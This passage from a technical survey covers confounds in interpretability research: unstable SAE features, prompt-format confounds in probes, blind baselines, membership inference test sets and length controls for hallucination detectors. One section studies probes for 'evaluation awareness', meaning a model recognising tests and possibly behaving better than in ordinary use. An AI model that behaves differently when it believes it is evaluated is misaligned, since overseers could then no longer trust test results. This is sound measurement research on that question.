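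Unstable features also had less effect on the model. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, but removing the stable features still worsened both reconstruction and prediction more.

This seems to contradict Delisle and Tan's finding that the most important features were the least reproducible. But tiles make up only about 1% of a dictionary, so a random sample contains few of them. Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility across all features.

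### Recurring subspaces

Unstable features share structure across runs, so they are not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that each run's unstable features lie mostly in a smaller subspace than its stable ones, and that the main directions of this subspace in one run also fit the unstable features of other runs. The model may therefore determine which region of activation space these features occupy, but not how an SAE should divide it.

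They built artificial data in which this happens. Of 100 true directions in a 32-dimensional space, 80 were unrelated and 20 lay in the same plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, while features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can describe the same plane about equally well, so different runs learned different sets. This shows the mechanism is possible, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in GPT-2.

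Large subspaces inevitably overlap to some extent. The unstable features in GPT-2 have an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, and two random subspaces of that size would overlap a lot. For features with an unusually large PC1 component, Delisle and Tan compared the overlap between runs with the overlap expected by chance. On a scale where 1 means identical subspaces, the overlap in GPT-2 was 0.68, against 0.59 by chance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, where the subspaces are much smaller, it was 0.36, against 0.04 by chance. The Qwen result is much stronger evidence that a subspace can recur when its individual features don't.

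### How much training data is needed?

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) used Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule to compare SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The table gives the percentage of features shared with the reference for Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that applies the limit on active features to a whole batch of tokens.

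| Type of SAE | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
| ReLU | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 |

Reconstruction was close to the reference much earlier, often by 25 million activations. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well before its individual features stabilize. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting feature stability alongside reconstruction error.

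These figures measure agreement with a larger run, not agreement between seeds, which may be lower. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show as examples, the feature has the same position in both dictionaries. With more than 16,000 positions, this would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights.

More data will not make every feature reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues proved that two SAEs converge on the same features as data grow if all the best solutions use the same directions and certain other conditions hold. The first condition fails for PC1 when many sets of tiles reconstruct it equally well. The share of unstable features in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

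### Why a recurring feature may not be a concept

Repeating the training changes the autoencoder's starting weights but not the language model or the text. Any surface property that consistently shifts activations will therefore tend to produce the same feature each time. If all the harmful prompts in a dataset come from one source, a feature for that source can reappear in every run and look like a feature for harm.

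Gerasimov and colleagues' results include many stable features of this kind. The word "substring" appears in about 740 of the 6,547 descriptions of stable features (11.3%) and about 400 of the 1,020 descriptions of unstable ones. A feature described in terms of a substring is therefore more likely to be stable than unstable. One stable feature responds to words that start with the letter L, and another to names that start with "Mc" or "Mac".

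Stable surface features can also reflect something the model uses. In the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found 114 SAE features that raise or lower the probability that the next token starts with a particular letter. Spelling helps a model predict text, so such features could well recur across seeds without representing what the text means.

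## Does a clean separation survive when prompt format is controlled?

A clean separation usually does not survive in the form that researchers first reported. Three studies from 2026 examined separations that seemed to show how a model reasons, or whether it can tell a test from ordinary use, and found that they largely followed the format, source or wording of the prompts. However, none of the studies shows that the models lack these concepts, and one of the controls would have given the same result whatever the model represented.

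### Aliased labels and crossed designs

Two effects are aliased, or confounded, when an experiment can estimate only their sum. *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, from the engineering handbook of the US standards agency NIST, describes testing three factors in four runs instead of eight. The experimenter sets the third factor to the product of the first two, so the third factor's estimated effect also includes any interaction between the first two.

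In studies of activations, the aliased effects are often the concept and the source of the text. If the concept shifts activations by $a$ and the source by $b$, and the two always occur together, the data reveal only the sum $a+b$. A crossed design includes all four combinations of a concept and a surface property. Let $\bar x_{cs}$ be the mean activation of inputs with concept $c$ and surface property $s$, each 0 or 1. If the two effects simply add up, then

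$$\tfrac12(\bar x_{11}-\bar x_{01})+\tfrac12(\bar x_{10}-\bar x_{00})=a,$$

because each difference compares inputs with the same surface property.

The three studies use probes and difference-of-means directions, which need labels. The problem also affects clustering, which needs no labels, because PC1 and k-means follow the same difference between group means when the groups lie far apart. A crossed dataset combines each concept with each prompt format, so a researcher can check which of the two a cluster follows.

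A concept may not form a cluster even when a probe can detect it. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two hidden numbers through a random network with 1,024 outputs. A linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly, but the numbers explained only about 20% of the variance in the activations. They explained 99% in a network of the same design that was trained with a penalty on large weights.

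### Deductive, inductive and abductive tasks

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested whether Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, represents deduction, induction and abduction as different kinds of reasoning. Deduction draws a necessary conclusion from rules, induction generalises from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation. The test used 250 tasks of each kind: logic problems from LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, science questions from ARC-Challenge for induction, and pairs of observations to explain from αNLI for abduction. The LogiQA and ARC tasks have four possible answers each, while the αNLI tasks have two.

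At layer 32, a linear probe on the last input token identified the reasoning type with 100% accuracy, and a two-dimensional UMAP plot showed three separate clusters. The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts each activation from the task's source, its number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained new probes on the remainder. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They concluded that format explains the entire separation.

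This conclusion doesn't follow, because source and reasoning type coincide exactly. The regression's best prediction for a LogiQA task is roughly the average LogiQA activation, which is also the average for deductive tasks. Subtracting it gives all three types the same average. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can then achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. For a probe $b+Wx$, a label $z$ and any convex loss $\mathcal L$, such as the one that logistic regression minimises,

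$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal L(b+Wx,\,z)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal L\bigl(b+W\,\mathbb{E}[x\mid z],\,z\bigr)=\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal L\bigl(b+W\,\mathbb{E}[x],\,z\bigr).$$

The inequality holds because the loss is convex, and the equality holds because every type has the same average. The last expression is the loss of a probe that gives the same output for every input. Accuracy would therefore fall to about chance even if layer 32 represented the reasoning types perfectly and contained no information about format.

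What remains after subtracting each group's average may also distinguish the types, because the subtraction moves a group without changing its shape. Sahoo and colleagues tried only linear probes, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that non-linear probes may still recover a property after its linear trace is gone.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their regression may remove real signal, and suggest removing only option count and response length. That would not settle whether the probe detects reasoning type either. The probe was still almost perfect when they compared only the two datasets with four options, but those datasets differ in subject and vocabulary as well as in reasoning type.

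Researchers who decode brain scans also regress out confounds. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* reports that this can push accuracy below chance unless they repeat the regression within each round of cross-validation. Doing that can't help here, because source and reasoning type coincide in every round.

The reported score of 33.3% for a classifier that saw only the number of options also seems to be wrong. Every two-option task is abductive, so a classifier can get all 250 of those right. If it labels every four-option task deductive, it gets another 250 right, for a total of 500 out of 750, or 66.7%. Option count is therefore a stronger cue than the study reports.

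A steering experiment provides evidence that doesn't depend on the regression. The researchers had the model retry tasks it had got wrong while they added the difference between two reasoning types' average activations. It solved 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same length. Five of the random directions did at least as well, which gives $p=(5+1)/(20+1)=0.286$. The result gives no sign that the direction affects reasoning, but the test used at most 15 tasks, so the gap amounts to little more than one task. Even a clear improvement would have been ambiguous, because the direction combines reasoning type and source.

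The researchers also compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of each type. The closest description matched the intended type in 42.5% of cases. They take this as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way for every type. But the measure is crude because it relies on the similarity of activations to three hand-written descriptions, and a low score may result from how those descriptions were written rather than how the model reasons.

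Comparing inputs within one source or category ensures that a separation doesn't just reflect differences between sources or categories. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) includes a label that is identical to the prompt's category, so category alone predicts it with an accuracy of 1.000. The paper excludes this result as tautological. It also tests whether activations predict if a model will refuse a question or invent an answer. Among questions about events after the model's training cutoff, the activations beat a classifier based on the prompt's words by 9.6 percentage points. Because these questions all belong to one category, differences between categories can't explain that result.

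### Exam questions and ordinary requests

A model that recognises a test might behave better than it does in ordinary use. Several groups have therefore looked for "evaluation awareness" in activations, usually by training a probe to separate benchmark questions from chat requests. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied the context of a prompt (evaluation or ordinary use) independently of its format (benchmark or free-form).

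The benchmark questions came from three standard tests, and the ordinary requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations. To get ordinary requests in benchmark format, Devbunova had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite ShareGPT requests as exam questions. The free-form evaluation prompts were the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a test of dialogue reasoning.

The standard probe was trained on 1,076 benchmark questions and 1,076 unaltered ShareGPT requests of matching lengths. The other probe was trained on all four groups. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe labelled "evaluation", using activations from layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

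| Context | Format | Source | Standard probe | Four-group probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Benchmark | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Evaluation | Free-form | MuTual, first turn | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary use | Free-form | ShareGPT | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary use | Benchmark | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe followed format almost perfectly, and results at other layers were similar. The probe almost never labelled ShareGPT requests "evaluation" when they had a formal, academic style but no exam template, so tone doesn't explain the result. Small details of the template also matter. Some rewrites contained an accidental "Answer:" field, and the probe labelled only 55–70% of multiple-choice rewrites "evaluation" until Devbunova removed these fields.

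The 94.5% is only partly a mistake by the probe, because the labels record where a prompt came from, and a request with four answer options added looks like a test question to a human reader too. The result still shows that this probe can't separate context from format.

Devbunova concludes that the four-group probe learned the underlying concept, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also describes it as recovering a genuine context signal. But all the ordinary-use prompts came from ShareGPT, and none of the evaluation prompts did, so the crossed design separates context from format but not from source. The test prompts were a random 20% of the same four groups, so a probe that recognised the sources would do just as well as one that learned the concept.

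Two results suggest that the probe learned to tell the sources apart. It labelled all of the MuTual prompts "evaluation", although each was only the first line of a dialogue, which gives little sign of a test. Devbunova also tried the probe on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, and it labelled all of them ordinary use. Those prompts may look like real requests, so this is weak evidence that the probe did not learn a concept of context, but they were the only prompts from new sources.

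The low error rate may also have a geometric explanation. If only context and format shifted the activations, the four group means would form a parallelogram, and no linear probe could separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. But if each source also adds a vector of its own, the four means generally don't lie in a plane, and a linear probe can separate any two groups from the other two. A useful control would be a probe trained on an arbitrary pairing, with MuTual and the rewritten requests on one side and the other two groups on the other. If it also succeeded, the context probe's success would be weak evidence that it detects context. A stricter test would use several sources for each context and keep some of them out of training.

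### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

Even with identical tasks, the result depends on how the researcher tells the model it is being tested. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six passages that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, then paired them to make 36 framings. For each framing, Noël placed the two passages around the same task texts and took the difference between the mean activations as the evaluation direction.

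Noël then scored each direction on 400 other prompts, half of the contrast being test questions and the other half real user requests. The score is

$$\max_\ell\ \lvert \mathrm{AUROC}_\ell-0.5\rvert,$$

the largest distance from guessing at any layer $\ell$. The table shows the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three framings. All three announce the same supervised trial and differ only in the description of ordinary use. The last column gives the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

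| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Service behind an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across all 36 framings, 21 correlations between model size and evaluation awareness were positive and 15 were negative. A researcher could report that evaluation awareness grows with model size, shrinks with it or is unrelated to it, depending on one paragraph of the prompt.

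But a correlation based on four models is weak evidence. If the scores were independent, normally distributed noise, every correlation from −1 to +1 would be equally likely, and a fifth would be 0.8 or stronger, positive or negative. That is about 7 of the 36 correlations, and Noël found 7. The wide range is therefore what we would expect if the scores had no relation to size.

Each framing still gives a fairly repeatable pattern for these four models, though the pattern may not extend to others. When Noël split the test prompts in half, the trends from the two halves had a correlation of 0.78 across framings, so the scores are not just noise from the choice of prompts. In two other model families, the correlations were also a mix of positive and negative, but most were positive (67% in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo-2).

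The sign matters because two published studies disagree about it. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that evaluation awareness rises with size across 15 models. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, reports an irregular or inverse relation within model families. Noël attributes the disagreement to wording, since both correlations fall within the range from the 36 framings. But that range runs from −0.99 to +0.94, so almost any result would fall within it. The two studies also tested different models. Wording could explain the disagreement, but this comparison doesn't show that it does. When Noël subtracted the score that choosing the best layer would produce by chance, the positive correlation across 15 models fell only from 0.60 to 0.56.

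### Why more prompts of the same kind don't help

Noël also estimated how reliably the scores rank models. With $k$ framings and $n$ sets of test prompts, the reliability is

$$\frac{V}{V+F/k+P/n+R/(kn)}.$$

Here $V$ is the variance from stable differences between models, $F$ is the variance from different framings favouring different models, $P$ is the same for test prompts, and $R$ is the remaining variance. For the Qwen2.5 models, reliability is 0.018 with one framing and one set of prompts. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, because they do not reduce $F$, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541.

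These figures come from only four models, and the size of the framing effect depends on how varied Noël made the passages. In OLMo-2, the reliability with one framing was 0.263, still far below the conventional standard of 0.80. Noël estimates that reaching 0.80 in that model would take about ten framings.

The directions also vary with wording. Directions from the same framing but different tasks had an average cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different framings. The first figure is high partly because subtracting two prompts with the same task removes most of what is specific to the task. Even a direction from a single task had a similarity of 0.99 to the one from all tasks.

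A similarity of 0.37 is far above what random directions would have, so the framings do share something. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in the directions to a component common to all framings, 39.9% to the evaluation passage and 31.5% to the ordinary-use passage. Each framing has 35 others to compare it with, of which five share its evaluation passage and five share its ordinary-use passage. These shares imply an average similarity of

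$$0.273+\tfrac{5}{35}(0.399)+\tfrac{5}{35}(0.315)\approx 0.375,$$

which matches the measured average. Two framings with neither passage in common would have a similarity of only about 0.27. The common component is the best candidate for a concept of evaluation, but it could also reflect vocabulary or tone that all six evaluation passages share.

### How a meaningless direction scores

Even when the framing is varied, the prompts used for scoring can still differ in format. In Noël's test set, the evaluation prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions and the ordinary prompts are real requests, so a classifier that uses only their words separates them with an AUROC of 0.993. Length alone gives 0.595. Almost any direction related to format or source could therefore get a high score.

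To measure this, Noël built directions with no consistent meaning. Manek's directions came from 204 questions, each in two copies with different answer letters. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the activations for the two copies of question $i$, the original direction is the average of $a_i-b_i$. Noël randomly reversed about half of these differences:

$$d=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\,(a_i-b_i),\qquad s_i\in\{-1,+1\}.$$

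This keeps the model, the prompts and the scoring but removes the meaning of the labels. Across four models and two prompt layouts, the resulting directions reached 70–116% of the published scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, and the meaningless directions averaged 0.220 with one layout and 0.203 with the other. The meaningless directions score high because the two kinds of prompt differ in many ways, the score counts separation in either direction, and it uses only the best layer.

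The same check on harmful and harmless instructions gave similar results. Across both concepts, the real direction beat the meaningless ones by at least two standard deviations in only 3 of 11 combinations of model and concept. This does not show that models fail to represent harm or evaluation. On the harmful prompts, AUROC was already close to 1, which left the real direction little room to do better.

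Matching the wording of the training prompts does not rule out surface differences as the explanation if the test prompts still differ by source. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a direction from 16 closely matched pairs, contrasting phrases such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". In six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the direction separated evaluation prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But all the evaluation prompts in the test came from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and all the ordinary ones came from WildChat, a collection of user conversations. The direction may therefore have separated the prompts by source.

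When Heidari and colleagues used only prompts from MASK, the direction could no longer benefit from differences between prompt sources. Its score then had a correlation below 0.19 with how clearly the model's response mentioned being tested, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. At least 94% of responses never mentioned a test, so there was little for any direction to predict. Steering activations towards the evaluation side did make such mentions more common, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction evidently influences what the models write about tests, but its scores don't show that it tracks whether they recognise one.

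### Clusters by format and clusters by concept

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared groupings directly by crossing seven concepts, such as antonym, synonym and past tense, with three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. Each of the 21 combinations had 50 prompts. Each prompt gave several examples of the concept and then a new word to complete.

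The researchers selected two sets of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, in models with up to 72 billion parameters. Heads in the first set had the largest effect on the model's answers when the researchers copied the heads' outputs into runs on scrambled prompts. Heads in the second set gave similar outputs for prompts with the same concept, whatever the format. The researchers call the summed outputs of the first set function vectors and those of the second set concept vectors.

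In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors cluster by format, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 within a format type. Function vectors for the same concept in open-ended and multiple-choice prompts are almost at right angles. Concept vectors cluster by concept instead, though some grouping by format remains. Only one attention head ranks in the top 50 for both kinds of vector.

The researchers chose the second set because its outputs group by concept, so finding concept clusters there is partly circular. The words in the prompts could also contribute to the clusters, since in any language past-tense prompts contain verbs and plural prompts contain nouns. The steering experiment is a better test because it used new prompts and measured the model's answers. In one example, the researchers mixed antonyms with translation into French in the prompt and then asked about "salty". A concept vector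 for antonyms raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 percentage points, whichever prompt format it came from. The function vector did so only when it came from open-ended English prompts. The one from multiple-choice prompts mainly made the model write an opening bracket, as if starting a multiple-choice answer.

Opiełka and colleagues found grouping by concept and grouping by format in the same model with the same prompts. The residual stream adds up the outputs of all heads, so clusters of whole activations may follow the format even when some heads represent the concept consistently.

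## How much of the separation can be had from the text alone?

The text alone often accounts for a large part of the separation, and sometimes all of it. Crossed datasets take work to build, so researchers also use an easier check called a blind baseline, a classifier that uses the text, or a few surface properties such as its length, but not the model's activations. If it separates two groups as well as the activations do, the separation is no evidence that the model represents anything beyond what the blind classifier used. For example, word counts alone separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with over 95% accuracy in most tests.

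The baseline has to be simple for this to work. A model computes its activations $\phi(x)$ from the text $x$, so for any label $y$ that depends only on the text,

$$I(y;\phi(x))\le I(y;x),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A powerful enough text classifier can therefore match any probe, even if the model represents the concept perfectly. A match tells us something only if the classifier could not have understood the text, for instance because it just counts words.

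A high blind score also doesn't show that the activation method uses the same cue. Suppose word counts and a probe each classify 90% of prompts correctly. They may make the same mistakes, or they may rely on different properties and disagree on as many as a fifth of the prompts. To find out whether they use the same cue, a researcher has to compare inputs that are alike in the surface property.

### Was this text in the training data?

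Membership inference is the task of determining whether a given text was in a model's training data. Researchers use it to look for copyrighted books or leaked test questions. Most methods (called attacks) use the model's output probabilities instead of its activations, but they need the same check. The inequality above doesn't apply here, because the label depends on how the model was trained. If the texts in the training data (members) and the other texts (non-members) come from the same distribution, no classifier that sees only the text can beat chance, so any accuracy above chance must come from information in the model.

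*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that eight published test sets fail this condition. On each one, a blind classifier beat the best published attack. In WikiMIA, the members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the non-members are pages from 2023 onwards. When 5% of the non-members were wrongly flagged, the best attack identified 43.2% of the members, checking whether the latest date in the text was before 2023 identified 52.3%, and a classifier that saw only which words occurred identified 94.7%. In a PCA plot of the dataset, members and non-members form separate clusters, which someone could mistake for a trace of training.

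Collection methods also leave traces. For a set of books from Project Gutenberg, an online library, the creators matched members and non-members by publication date. But the library had added the non-members to its site later, after changing some of its links from ".htm" to ".html". When each method wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, a blind classifier that could exploit such details identified 55.1% of the members, compared with 18.8% for the best attack.

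In LAION-MI, a set of image captions, the non-members are machine translations into English. Its creators used a PCA plot to check that the two groups matched. But 0.3% of the members contain a special space character that the translation software cannot produce. Such differences are too rare to add much variance, so they don't show up in a PCA plot. They still helped a blind classifier identify 8.9% of the members, compared with 2.5% for the best attack.

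These results don't prove that the attacks themselves detect dates or formatting. In three of the eight comparisons, the blind classifier won by less than one percentage point. Without the formatting, it identified only 16.6% of the members in the Gutenberg books, slightly fewer than the best attack. On another set of books, its AUROC fell from 0.914 to 0.803, below the best attack's 0.880, when no author appeared in both its training and test data. Das and colleagues conclude that we cannot rule out that the attacks use such differences, which is enough to make the test sets unsuitable.

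*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed the shift by using checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. It took members from the data the model saw before a checkpoint and non-members from the data that came after it. Developers shuffle the data before training, so the two sets should differ only in whether the model had seen them by that checkpoint.

This worked, since blind classifiers scored close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.490–0.505 on The Pile, which Pythia models are trained on, and 0.491–0.496 on Dolma, the training data of another open model, OLMo. The published attacks did hardly any better, at 0.487–0.513 on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and 0.490–0.521 on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo. The standard errors are about 0.013, so even 0.521, the highest score among five attacks, is only 1.6 standard errors above chance. Much of the earlier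 success therefore probably came from the test sets. Models may still retain a trace of their training data, since Wang and colleagues cite a successful attack that needs much more computation because it involves training many reference models.

Cleaning data can also create a shift between members and non-members. One benchmark removed non-members that overlapped with the training data but did not filter the members in the same way, which left fewer common passages among the non-members. On some versions of that benchmark, a classifier based on word counts separated the two groups with an AUROC of up to 0.86.

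### Length and hallucination

For most concepts, researchers can't make the text uninformative in this way, because the concept is a property of the text. They can still test individual cues. One of the most studied is response length in the detection of hallucinations, which are statements by a model that are false or that its source doesn't support.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared detectors with simple measures of length on three sets of questions. One detector, Eigenscore, uses activations to measure how much a model's answers to the same question differ. Another, semantic entropy, measures how much the answers differ in meaning. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average AUROC was 0.747 for Eigenscore, 0.773 for semantic entropy and 0.751 for the standard deviation of the answers' lengths. On Mistral-7B, it was 0.694 for Eigenscore, 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.713 for the answers'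 average length.

The comparison slightly favours length, because it uses whichever length measure did best on each model. One such measure, the standard deviation, scored only 0.610 on Mistral-7B. The best detector also beat the best length measure on both models, by 0.02 to 0.03. Still, Eigenscore correlates with length at 0.83 on one model and 0.89 on the other, so length could plausibly explain its success.

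Answer length can also affect the labels. Many earlier evaluations counted an answer as wrong if it shared too few words with a reference answer, and answers of more than 100 tokens consistently failed this test whether or not they were correct. In one test on Mistral-7B, Eigenscore reached an AUROC of 0.873 with these word-overlap labels but 0.669 when GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

Even with accurate labels, we should expect longer responses to contain more hallucinations. If each sentence has an independent 5% chance of being unsupported, a four-sentence response has a 19% chance of containing at least one unsupported sentence, and a 16-sentence response has a 56% chance. Length is therefore a useful cue for catching bad responses, but it is a confound when testing whether activations represent a lack of support.

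### Comparing responses of similar length

A researcher can control for length by stratifying, sorting responses into groups of similar length and calculating the AUROC within each group. The overall AUROC compares every hallucinated response with every sound one, and with ten groups of equal size, at most about a tenth of these pairs fall within the same group. A detector that relies entirely on length could therefore score well overall and still score close to 0.5 within groups.

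*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) grouped responses by length from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked every passage that the source text did not support. Among Llama-2-13B's responses, the share with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Length alone predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the 46 uncertainty measures tested. Within the fifths, its AUROC averaged only 0.54–0.57, as expected when responses have similar lengths.

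One uncertainty measure, based on attention weights, scored 0.69 overall on Llama-2-13B and between 0.50 and 0.77 within the fifths, with higher scores for longer responses. Two others, based on token probabilities, scored 0.64–0.75 in every fifth of Mistral-7B's responses but were near or below chance on both Llama models. Agnimo and colleagues conclude that length doesn't explain the performance of every measure. The token-probability measures evidently detect something beyond length in Mistral-7B but not in the Llama models.

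A probe by Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, held up much better on RAGTruth. A separate "observer" model reads the source, the question and the finished response. The probe uses the observer's middle-layer activations, averaged over the response, to predict whether the response contains anything unsupported. With Qwen2.5-14B as the observer, the probe had an AUROC of 0.894 on 2,700 test responses. Length alone scored 0.664, and the probe still scored 0.881 when the researchers compared each response only with others in the same tenth by length.

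Task type matters more than length here. The test set has equal numbers of question-answering, summarisation and data-to-text responses, and the share with hallucinations ranges from 17.8% to 64.3% by task. From these rates, one can calculate that a classifier using only the task type would reach an AUROC of about 0.73. Within tasks, the probe averaged 0.859, so task type explains part of its overall score, but far from all of it. Length predicted hallucination at close to chance on summarisation (0.515) and data-to-text (0.482), where the probe scored 0.838 and 0.880. Rathmayr and colleagues did not isolate other properties that might correlate with hallucination.

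LettuceDetect, a text classifier trained to mark unsupported passages, scored 0.864 on the same responses. It is also a blind baseline, and its score is close to the probe's. But it learned to compare the response with the source, so its success doesn't suggest that the probe relies on a surface property. Because the observer did not write the responses, the probe's result shows only that a model represents the lack of support when it reads a response. It doesn't show that the model that wrote the response represented this while writing it.

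Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, studied a narrower kind of hallucination, in which an AI agent using a tool fills in details the user never gave, such as the date of a flight. Their detector adds a small set of trained weights to the model, which change its activations to make these errors easier to detect. It had an AUROC of 0.966 on Qwen3-4B. When they split the tool calls into four groups by length, its AUROC for telling valid calls from faulty ones was 0.955–0.980 within each group. It was 0.865 for the longest tenth of calls, but there were only 31 of these.

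A blind rule that checks whether each value appears in the conversation scored only 0.670, because about half of the invented values also appear there. A language model trained to judge the text alone reached 0.915, so the blind score again depends heavily on the strength of the classifier.

A linear probe on the unmodified activations scored only 0.782, and 0.616 on tasks from another dataset. The blind rule scored 0.731 on those tasks, so the activations gave the probe no advantage. The detector still reached 0.925, but that score shows more about what training can build from the model's activations than about what the model already represents linearly.

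The table puts the scores for four of these methods side by side.

| Method | AUROC | Blind AUROC | AUROC within length groups | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenscore, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.747 | 0.751 (variation in length) | Not available | No evidence of anything beyond length |
| Attention measure, Llama-2-13B | 0.69 | 0.75 (length) | 0.50–0.77 | Some signal beyond length, mainly in long responses |
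| Observer probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.894 | 0.664 (length) | 0.881 | Length explains little |
| Tool-call detector, Qwen3-4B | 0.966 | 0.670 (word matching) | 0.955–0.980 | Neither length nor word matching explains it |

Within-group scores matter most when the blind score is high. Without them, we can't tell whether Eigenscore measures length or something else that predicts errors about equally well. The attention measure scores similarly overall, but its within-group scores show that it contains some further information.

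### Predicting the length of an answer

Length can also be the property that a probe is trained to predict. When Merzouk and colleagues predicted the length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to school maths problems, their probe had an average error of 42.3 tokens, against 58.7 for a constant guess. A regression on two surface features of the prompt, its length and its words, had an error of 50.5. Prompt length alone gave 52.4 and the words alone 52.0, so the two features contain mostly the same information.

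No method that sees only the prompt can predict the length exactly, because the model chooses its words partly at random. The researchers generated ten answers to each problem and compared the length of each answer with the median of the other nine. The average difference was 34.8 tokens, which is roughly the lowest error possible. Of the possible improvement over a constant guess, the surface features achieved

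$$\frac{58.7-50.5}{58.7-34.8}\approx 34\%,$$

and the probe achieved 69%.

The activations therefore contain information about answer length that these surface features miss. That information may reflect how Llama will solve the problem, or just how many steps the problem needs, which word counts capture poorly. Predicting Llama's answer lengths from another model's activations would help tell these possibilities apart. If that worked equally well, the probe would probably be detecting the problem's difficulty.

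A different control tests whether a probe succeeds only because it has many adjustable weights. For the probe that estimates the remaining length at every token, the researchers trained two copies on shuffled targets. The copies had errors of 66.5 and 67.6 tokens, close to the 70.2 of a constant guess, while the real probe's error was 34.5. For one copy, the researchers shuffled the targets only within each answer, so it could still learn the answer's average remaining length. Because that hardly reduced the error, most of the real probe's advantage must come from tracking how far along the answer is.

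### Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences

In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) tested 25 models with up to 14 billion parameters on pairs of sentences such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". The sentences in a pair have almost the same words and length, so a blind classifier has little to use. The probe was a difference-of-means direction in the last layer.

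The researchers trained probes on each of 40 datasets, which cover different grammatical errors, and tested them on all 40. In about 56% of these combinations, averaged across models, the probe clearly beat probes trained on shuffled labels. But datasets can share surface properties as well as grammar, so the researchers measured how similar each pair of datasets was in sentence length, vocabulary and average activations. Probes tended to be more accurate on datasets similar to the ones they were trained on. After the researchers used a regression to remove the effects of these similarities, accuracy was still well above that of the shuffled probes. The regression can't rule out a shared cue that the three measures miss. It may also remove some real signal, because datasets that involve similar grammar may have similar activations.

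Two other controls test this more directly. In the example, the error first appears at the word "likes". Probes detected a signal when trained on the error itself or on the final punctuation mark, but nothing beyond noise when trained on the token just before the error, even though the wording of some pairs already differed by that point.

The second control is for probability, since models usually assign higher probability to grammatical sentences. Li and Kim trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that had learned probability would tend to mislabel ordinary sentences, but average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model.

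The direction is not purely grammatical, however. About 11% of the probes trained on grammar also worked on datasets about other properties, such as whether an event is plausible or a statement is true.

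## Can surface variation be removed without removing the concept?

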